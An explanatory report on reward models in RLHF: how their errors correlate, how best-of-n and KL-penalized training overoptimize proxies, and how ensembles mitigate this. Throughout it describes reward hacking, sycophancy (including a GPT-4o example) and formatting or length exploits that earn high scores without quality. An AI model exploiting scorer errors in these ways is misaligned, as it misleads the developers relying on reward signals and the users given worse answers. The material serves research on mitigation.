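# Whether the errors of separate reward models are correlated, and what happens when a system selects on several at once

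## Reward models, their errors, and selection on several at once

A reward model gives a response a score meant to predict how good people would judge it to be. Developers of language models need such scores because most of what people ask for has no exact test. No program can check whether an apology is tactful, but a person who reads two apologies can usually say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model further to get higher scores from the reward model.

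A reward model's score is a proxy for the target quality, which developers rarely observe directly. Every proxy has errors, and optimization tends to find the responses that the proxy scores too high. Many systems now optimize against several scores at once. The training signal in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) combines a reward model for helpfulness with a second model that scores harmfulness. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate language model whose reward starts from exact checks and adds a penalty when a reward model's score falls below a threshold for that prompt. Whether such combinations protect against scoring errors depends largely on whether the scores are wrong on the same responses.

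### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that the difference in strength sets the odds of winning a comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. To build a reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimize the loss −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) over a large set of human choices. The loss for a pair is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response three points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores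 it three points below.

Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and because raters compare responses to the same prompt, it can differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the training loss. Anyone who wants to average the scores of two reward models has to put them on a common scale first.

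### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n: draw n responses from a fixed language model, score them all, keep the highest. The language model's weights stay as they were, but the responses that come out now follow a different distribution. KL divergence measures how different. It is the average, over the new responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

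KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. A thousand draws give about 5.9 nats and sixty thousand about 10, so the number of draws needed rises quickly with the KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although earlier papers had stated it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with only two equally likely outputs. Its true KL can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, where n draws almost never repeat a response, the formula is close to exact.

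Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The model in training, known as the policy, produces responses, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, so that the objective becomes

expected reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one response outscores another by two points, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 when λ = 1, and about 3,000 when λ = 0.25. Because r includes any scoring error, an error changes a response's probability as much as a real difference in quality that moves the score by the same amount.

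### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy so far that target quality stalls or falls while the proxy score keeps rising. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, the model really does improve on the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong measure. Reward hacking is the resulting behaviour, which earns a high score by exploiting the scorer's errors.

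The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments are too expensive to collect throughout an optimization run, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which 10% were held out for testing. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

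One of their sample questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Using a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a description of a tornado, which the proxy put at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. (Single questions are erratic, and on this one the gold score recovered at much larger n.)

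Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed smooth curves. With d = √KL and R the gain in gold score over the starting model, the fits were

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β; at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held, so it was a true prediction. They attribute the α term's shortfall against the proxy to selection on plain noise in the score, and the β term mostly to responses so unlike the proxy's training data that its scores no longer track quality.

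Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. The KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, and it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also gives a reason to doubt that its synthetic setting carries over to real ones, namely that "there is substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models). Its gold model and all its proxies were GPT-3-style models. The experiment measures a proxy's error against the gold model, so the curves miss any error relative to human judgment that the two share.

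Later work has kept the basic shape but revised some details. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It proves that in a simplified model the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. It also reports experiments in which peak gold scores closely fitted the predicted dependence on M. More data therefore allows a larger safe budget, but the effect is slow. As M increases from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

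*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design for creative writing, using reward models that write out a verdict on which of two stories is better. Some gave the verdict at once and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of test responses, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered at once reached the higher peak gold rating. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. The new result makes that look doubtful, although the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

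The conclusion about policy size may need revising too. Gao and colleagues found that a 1.2-billion and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL, whereas with reasoning judges, the largest policy of Raychev and colleagues peaked around training step 130 and the next largest around step 320. These results don't directly contradict each other, because training steps and KL measure different things. The earlier caveat also applies, because the gold model used by Raychev and colleagues was a judge that answered immediately and came from the same Qwen3 family as the proxies. They raise the possibility that part of the winning judges' advantage reflects preferences those judges shared with the gold model. When a different model compared samples of the two groups' stories, the result was 42 wins in 80, close to chance.

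### Length, sycophancy and formatting

Three errors recur throughout research on reward models.

*Length bias* is a tendency to score longer responses higher whether or not they are more helpful. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of about 170 words to nearly 480. An older reward model did no better than chance at ranking the short correct answers above wrong ones, but it usually ranked the padded versions above the wrong ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored the padded answers lower, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

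*Sycophancy* is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, after an update in April 2025, responded with admiration to a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". A reward model makes this error when it gives a higher score to the response that goes along with the user's mistake. Fein and colleagues test for it by adding a wrong suggestion to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right, and checking whether the wrong answer then gets the top score.

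*Formatting bias* is a reward model's tendency to reward bold text, lists, headings or exclamation marks for their own sake. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two responses to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is plain and correct, while the other opens with "Sure!", puts key phrases in bold and invents an "autumn hormone". A widely used reward model scored the incorrect response at −3.031 and the correct one at −3.047. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap gives the incorrect response only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it would choose the incorrect response over the correct one every time.

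The three overlap in practice. The autumn-hormone answer is both longer and prettier, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that length and sycophancy are statistically associated in language model responses.

### Which correlation is in question

"Correlated reward models" can mean at least three things: that two models' scores rise and fall together, that their errors do, or that a proxy correlates with the truth, which describes one model's accuracy. This report is about correlation between errors. People often infer it from one of the other correlations, but that inference is invalid.

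Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put each model's score on a common scale and write it as a sum:

score = target quality + prompt offset + error

Only the error can change which response to a prompt scores highest, because it varies between responses while the offset is the same for all of them. Two models that both track quality will have correlated scores even if their errors are unrelated. The table shows this for two equally good models, assuming that error is unrelated to quality and setting the variance of quality to 1.

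| Variance of each model's error | Correlation between errors (ρ) | Correlation between scores | Correlation of each score with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

When the error variance is 1, each model's accuracy is the same for every value of ρ, so testing the models separately against the truth can't detect shared error. The accurate pair at the bottom has no shared error, yet its scores are more strongly correlated than those of the pair with ρ = 0.5. Finding ρ requires subtracting the truth, or a good substitute for it, from each score and correlating the remainders.

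The comparison also has to be made among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge can look accurate across a large mixed set just by detecting that difference. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Landesberg on 5,000 prompts, in which a judge's correlation with human labels over the whole set badly overstated how useful it was for choosing among four answers to one prompt.

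### What makes two reward models separate

Developers call reward models "separate" in several senses, which differ in what the models still share. The version that takes the least compute changes only the random seed. The models share a base model and a set of comparisons, but their scoring layers start from different values and they see the examples in a different order. A version that takes more compute starts from base models that come from different pretraining runs and fits each to the same comparisons. Afrin and Shihab's summary of earlier experiments favours this second version, because variety that exists before the reward models are fitted helps more than variety introduced only during fitting.

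Neither of these changes the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters favour answers that affirm their own stance, the learned reward favours agreement, even without sampling noise. Every model fitted to those raters' choices could have the same error. Using different data and architectures should help, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the models differ. Of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, three came from a single training pipeline and differed only in their base model. The same few families of language models also supply many of the responses in the public preference datasets.

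Reward models can also have different objectives, such as helpfulness, safety or factual accuracy. Each model's error is then measured against a different true value, so two models can score the same response differently without either being wrong. They can still share an error, as when both score longer responses too highly.

There are three positions on how these errors affect joint selection, which means choosing or training responses on several proxies combined into one decision. The optimistic position is that separate reward models make largely separate mistakes, so combining them leaves less error for an optimizer to exploit. The second is that the errors the models share survive the combination, and optimization then concentrates on exactly those errors. The third is that the combining rule can itself cause a failure, even when the individual scores are reasonably good.

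## What selecting on an average does to shared and separate errors

All three positions share the same mathematics for the simplest kind of joint selection, in which J reward models score responses for the same target quality, a developer puts the scores on a common scale, and the system selects on their plain average.

### The variance of an average error

Write the error of model j on a response as

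e_j = c + u_j

where c is the shared error, the same for every model, and u_j is the separate error of model j. If every model scores bold text half a point too high, that half point belongs to c. If only one of them also overrates answers that open with a question, the excess belongs to that model's u_j. The average of the J scores then has the error

c + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_J)/J

The shared error comes through at full size, whereas the separate errors partly cancel. Let each model's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two models' errors. The shared part then has variance ρσ², and each separate part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². If the separate parts are independent, averaging divides their variance by J, so the variance of the average error is

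v = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Afrin and Shihab prove the formula without assuming this split. The variance of a sum of J errors is the sum of J individual variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing the total by J² gives v.

As the number of models J grows, the variance v falls toward a floor of ρσ². Five models achieve 80% of the reduction that an unlimited number could, whatever the value of ρ. But when ρ = 0.6, averaging can remove at most 40% of the variance.

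The effective number of models expresses the same fact as a head count: how many models with independent errors would average as well as the J correlated ones. Setting σ²/J_eff equal to v gives

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have long used this correction for samples drawn in clusters, because twenty pupils from one classroom represent a country's pupils less well than twenty from different schools.

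| Number of models (J) | J_eff at ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.99 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

At ρ = 0.6, going from five models to twenty raises the effective number of models only from 1.47 to 1.61. Keeping five models and halving ρ to 0.3 raises it from 1.47 to 2.27.

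Unequal weights don't reduce an error that affects all the models equally, since any weights that sum to 1 leave that error, c, unchanged. They can help when the models have the same bias to different degrees. If one model overrates length by one unit and another by two, weights of 2 and −1 cancel the bias. But a developer has to know the errors to choose such weights, and can't identify the shared part from the scores alone.

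### How selection divides between quality and error

The variance describes errors across all responses, but best-of-n keeps only the response with the highest score. A high score usually comes partly from high quality and partly from a large positive error. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the division when quality and error are independent and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

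expected quality at score s = mean quality + (s − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Selection raises both quality and error, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a response that scores two points above the mean is on average only one point above the mean in quality. Gao and colleagues call this the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same effect makes the top scorer in one exam likely to do somewhat worse in the next.

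For an average of J models, the error variance in the formula is v, and the shared and separate parts of the error take shares proportional to ρσ² and (1 − ρ)σ²/J. In an invented example, quality and each model's error are normal with variance 1, ρ = 0.6, and the system keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77. A single model's scores have variance 2, so the winning score is on average 1.77 × √2, or 2.50, above the mean, and quality accounts for half of that. The average of five models has variance 1 + 0.68, and its winning score is on average 2.29 above the mean.

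| Scorer | Quality selected | Shared error selected | Separate error selected | Total error selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Average of five, ρ = 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Average of five, ρ = 0 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Error-free scorer | 1.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the five correlated models cuts the total error by about a quarter and improves the chosen response. It also slightly increases the shared error, from 0.75 to 0.82, which raises it from 60% of the total to 88%. With less separate noise in the score, selection acts more strongly on everything the models have in common, whether quality or bias. Combining models can therefore both dilute error, because the total falls, and concentrate it, because more of what remains is shared.

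At a fixed n, averaging increases shared error only slightly, and even an unlimited number of models would raise it only to 0.84. The increase is larger if the developer responds to the better scorer by searching harder. With about 70 draws, the average of five models selects as much total error as the single model did with 16. Quality rises from 1.25 to 1.84, but shared error also rises, from 0.75 to 1.10. That trade is worthwhile for someone who cares about overall quality, but it may not be for someone worried about one particular shared bias, such as sycophancy.

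### A ceiling on the overstatement

Real errors need not be normal. Afrin and Shihab prove a more general result about overstatement, the amount by which the selected response's average score exceeds its true quality. Leaving aside offsets that are the same for every response to a prompt, they show that

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln n)

Here v bounds the variance of the average error. The error must be "sub-Gaussian", meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Quality can have any distribution, and the n candidates need not be independent.

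The proof starts with the largest error among the n candidates, which the selected response's error can't exceed. For any positive λ, e raised to λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the same exponential over all n candidates, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the mean of each term to e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln n)/λ + λv/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n / v).

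If v = σ²/J_eff, the ceiling depends on n and the models only through (ln n)/J_eff. An ensemble searching n^J_eff candidates therefore has the same ceiling as a single model searching n. For a single model searching 16 candidates, the equivalent for five models at ρ = 0.6 is about 59, not far from the 70 in the exact calculation. For five models with independent errors, it is 16⁵, or about a million.

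The ceiling is loose. In the illustration it is 2.35 for the single model and 1.94 for the five correlated ones, about twice the error actually selected. Afrin and Shihab checked their formulas on simulated normal data, with 50,000 prompts for each of 120 combinations of J, ρ and n. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the ceiling. They also put an upper limit of 2√(2v ln n) on the quality lost by not picking the best candidate, and the simulated loss stayed below 12% of that limit.

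The result also holds when the search reacts to earlier scores, as long as the errors stay centred on zero and sub-Gaussian given everything the search has already seen. Reinforcement learning can easily violate that condition, because it moves the policy toward responses whose errors are large and positive. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude from the result training in which the policy keeps adapting to the reward model and the condition fails.

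### Why quality can actually fall

The normal model used so far does not reproduce the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. In this model, quality's share of the selected score is always above zero, so selecting a higher score always raises expected quality, though shared error makes the gain smaller. Even if ρ = 1 and the error has a hundred times the variance of quality, best-of-16 improves quality by 0.18 on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that a decline requires a different error distribution or some other mechanism.

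One candidate is heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of training with a KL penalty, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy can combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

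In their proof, Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that shifts a little probability onto extremely overrated responses. As an invented example, suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above 100 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average error by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.08 nats. If the policy instead produces errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 responses, the average error again rises by about 1.5 points, but the divergence is below 0.002 nats. Quality barely changes because nearly all responses stay the same. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, not that training finds them, and they think training would more likely move further from the starting model.

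*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each response's probability. In the same example, the χ² divergence rises from about 100 to about 10,000 as the KL divergence falls, so a χ² penalty would rule out the manoeuvre.

Light tails give the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without bound.

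Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out the limit of best-of-n in *Whether or Where?* for the case where quality has a maximum and the error is independent of quality. With normal errors, the expected quality of the chosen response approaches the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average of unselected responses. An extreme score can come from high quality or from a large error. Under normal errors, each extra point of error is much less probable than the one before, so an extreme score is evidence of high quality. Under heavier tails, an extra point of error barely changes the probability, so the score stops carrying information about quality.

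Gui and colleagues then simulated best-of-n with up to 512 draws. When errors came from any of four heavy-tailed distributions, quality rose and then fell as the number of draws increased, at all six levels of proxy accuracy they tried. Greater accuracy delayed the fall and made it smaller but did not prevent it.

Best-of-n is still safer than KL-penalized training in this respect. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails shrink like e^(−x^θ), where θ below 1 means heavy. The reward that best-of-n can reach then grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), which is √(ln n) for normal tails (θ = 2) and (ln n)² for θ = 1/2. Best-of-n also can't reach extreme rewards while its KL divergence stays near zero, because that divergence grows with ln n.

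Afrin and Shihab warn that heavy tails can make their ceiling far too optimistic even when the variance is accurate. If only the variance v is known, a classical inequality for n independent draws gives the best available ceiling on the expected largest error, which is √v × (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). At n = 1,000 that is about 22√v, compared with 3.7√v under the sub-Gaussian condition.

Averaging separate heavy-tailed errors delays the failure without removing it. When a sum of such errors is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If each of five models has an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, their average exceeds a large x roughly when one of the five errors exceeds 5x, which has probability 5/(5x)³, or 1/(25x³). Extreme overestimates become 25 times rarer than with one model, but their probability still falls only as 1/x³. A single model with heavy-tailed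 errors gives the whole average a heavy tail, even if the other four have light-tailed errors.

Available measurements suggest that real reward models don't have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored only about two points above the chat model's average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model, for a gain of about 0.02 points. Scores on random token sequences were more ambiguous, and the team could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, though they suggest it.

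### Errors that depend on the response

Kwa and colleagues therefore favour another explanation of the measured decline, that error and quality are not independent. In that case, the tails of the error distribution alone no longer determine whether selecting for high scores improves quality. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every quality level. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and is exactly zero for all others. To score 10 without error, a response would have to be ten standard deviations above average. A mediocre response can get the same score with an error of 4.5 standard deviations, which is rare but far more probable. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre responses, and expected quality returns to the average.

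If the errors are largest for poor responses, selection can do worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed with a variance that depends on quality, best-of-n picks responses at the quality level with the largest error variance as n grows without bound. In four of six simulated cases where errors were largest at low quality, performance peaked and then fell within 512 draws. In one failing case, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

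El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error (the gap between goal and measure) determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that dependence between the goal and the error also matters. In one of its examples, large errors tend to accompany low quality, and optimization drives quality toward zero. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the tail alone would suggest.

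For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, turn the idea into a formula. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

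n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

When the means differ by one point, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25.

Averaging helps here only to the extent that the extra variation is separate error. In another invented case, the means differ by one point and the variances are 1 for correct answers and 2.25 for wrong ones, so n* is about 7. If the additional 1.25 is separate error, averaging five models reduces it to 0.25, and n* rises above 10¹⁵. If it is shared error, n* stays at about 7 however many models the developer adds.

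The evidence on current reward models is mixed. Yano and colleagues used six high-ranking reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, and in some of these settings accuracy fell as n grew. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark, all on a programming benchmark. On that benchmark, even with only 32 programs to choose from, picking the one that the reward model InternLM2-7B scored highest lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points compared with picking one at random. The two results are compatible, since a test with 32 responses can't detect a decline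 that begins at n = 3,000.

Errors on unfamiliar responses, which Gao and colleagues blame for most of the decline, are another case of dependent error. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score length highly, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model on fresh human labels k times during reinforcement learning would add βd ln k to the final gold score, in the notation of their reinforcement learning curve, assuming the coefficients stay constant between rounds. Retraining would not prevent selection on ordinary noise.

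Laidlaw and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of reward hacking. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and count it as hacked if optimizing it leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but reinforcement learning on average speed broke the correlation and made commutes longer. The correlation also broke down in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

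The variance identity has the same limitation, because σ² and ρ depend on the set of responses and an optimizer changes that set. Five reward models might have nearly independent errors on audit data and still all overrate the same unusual responses once a policy begins to produce them.

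## The case that combining reward models reduces overoptimization

Optimization moves a policy toward responses unlike those in the reward models' training data. On the optimistic view, separate models' scores differ most on those responses. Models fitted to the same comparisons must score familiar responses similarly, or their training loss would be high. The comparisons constrain the scores of unfamiliar responses much less, so those scores depend on arbitrary factors such as a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. An unfamiliar response that one model overrates is therefore likely to get an ordinary score from the others.

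If reward models make unrelated errors, requiring a high score from every model makes exploits very rare. Suppose each of five models badly overrates one response in ten, independently of the others. Any given model would badly overrate about 1,250 of 12,500 sampled responses. All five would badly overrate the same response only about once in 100,000 samples, so most searches of 12,500 would contain no such response.

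### Three ways to combine five scores

The first systematic test of this idea on language models is by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance-penalized: the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean

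In an invented example, a response exploits a flaw in the first of five reward models and scores 6, 1, 1, 0 and 2. The mean is 2 and the worst case is 0. The squared distances from the mean are 16, 1, 1, 4 and 0, so the variance is 4.4. With λ = 0.5, the variance-penalized score is 2 − 0.5 × 4.4 = −0.2. The table compares this response with two that exploit no flaw.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
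|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of the first model | 6, 1, 1, 0, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Decent answer | 2, 1, 1, 2, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Very good answer that the fifth model underrates | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.7 |

The first model alone would score the exploit four points above the decent answer. Averaging cuts that lead to half a point, but best-of-n would still choose the exploit if these were the only two candidates. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty both rank the decent answer above the exploit. However, the worst-case rule also rejects the very good answer because of one low score, while the variance penalty keeps it first.

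The worst-case rule gives each response the lowest score that any of the models assigns it. If every response has at least one model that does not overrate it, even if that model differs between responses, the lowest score never exceeds the true quality. A policy with an average worst-case score of 2 then has an average true quality of at least 2, however strongly it was optimized.

### Five small models against a large one

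Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model, which later served as the policy, wrote pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. The team then trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels.

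Each ensemble had five proxy reward models of the same size, trained on identical data with identical settings except for the random seed. Changing only the seed is the weakest way in common use to make reward models differ, so a good result would be more encouraging. In a second version of the experiment, the team flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time.

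The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when labels were noisy. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization with either clean or noisy labels. The mean rule showed none with clean labels, but its gold score eventually fell with noisy labels.

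Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. Win rates avoid this problem and look more modest. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, an ensemble's chosen response had a higher gold score than a single proxy's about 58% of the time under all three rules. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was 72% for the mean rule and 74% for the variance-penalized rule.

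Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, for which the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated the rest without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. When the team extended training with noisy labels from 3,000 steps to 10,000, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

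Two further observations support the explanation that most exploits are specific to one model. Under best-of-n, some of the five single proxies overoptimized and others didn't, although they differed only in their seed. Their loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict which ones would overoptimize, and the proxy with the highest loss was among those that didn't. A developer who can't tell in advance which seed is safe has a good reason to use several.

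When the policy trained on the mean of five reward models' scores, the variance among those scores nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. The policy was therefore moving toward responses the models disagreed on, as it would if it were exploiting their separate errors. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%.

A more recent test confirms that ensembles help but not that the conservative rules are best. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models on human preference labels, again varying only the seed. On helpfulness comparisons, a single model picked the preferred response 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the ensembles picked it about 55% of the time under each of the three rules.

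Fu and Xue were mainly interested in an alternative to ensembles, a reward model that trains several internal sub-networks and then averages their weights into one ordinary network. They used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the resulting policy with policies trained on the ensembles. The best version of the merged model won 28% of comparisons with the worst-case ensemble and lost 12%, but it won 22% and lost 18% against the mean ensemble. Another version lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won, yet beat both conservative ensembles. The mean ensemble therefore did best of the three against the merged model, the opposite of what one would expect from its decline with noisy labels in the earlier experiment.

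### One backbone, several heads

Ensembles are expensive. Fu and Xue measured four times the scoring time and four times the training time for their four models. A cheaper variant keeps one backbone, the large body of the language model that turns a text into a list of numbers called features, and puts several small scoring layers, or heads, on top of it. If f(x) is the list of features for text x, head i computes

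score_i = w_i · f(x)

where w_i is that head's own list of weights. Adding a head costs almost nothing, because the backbone processes each text only once.

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a shared backbone with three complete reward models, using the worst-case rule for both. The proxies and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during reinforcement learning. Both ensembles avoided most of that decline and reached similar gold scores. The shared version also trained faster because it needed one pass through the comparisons, while each complete model needed three.

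It is less clear that the heads provide real diversity. Two heads can weigh the features differently, but neither can use information that the backbone leaves out. If the features don't encode whether a cited fact is true, every head will miss a false one. We should also expect the heads to disagree little because, for a given backbone, the Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of a head's weights, so every local minimum is also a global one. Heads that train long enough on the same comparisons therefore move toward the same solution, and much of their remaining difference comes from their starting points and from stopping early.

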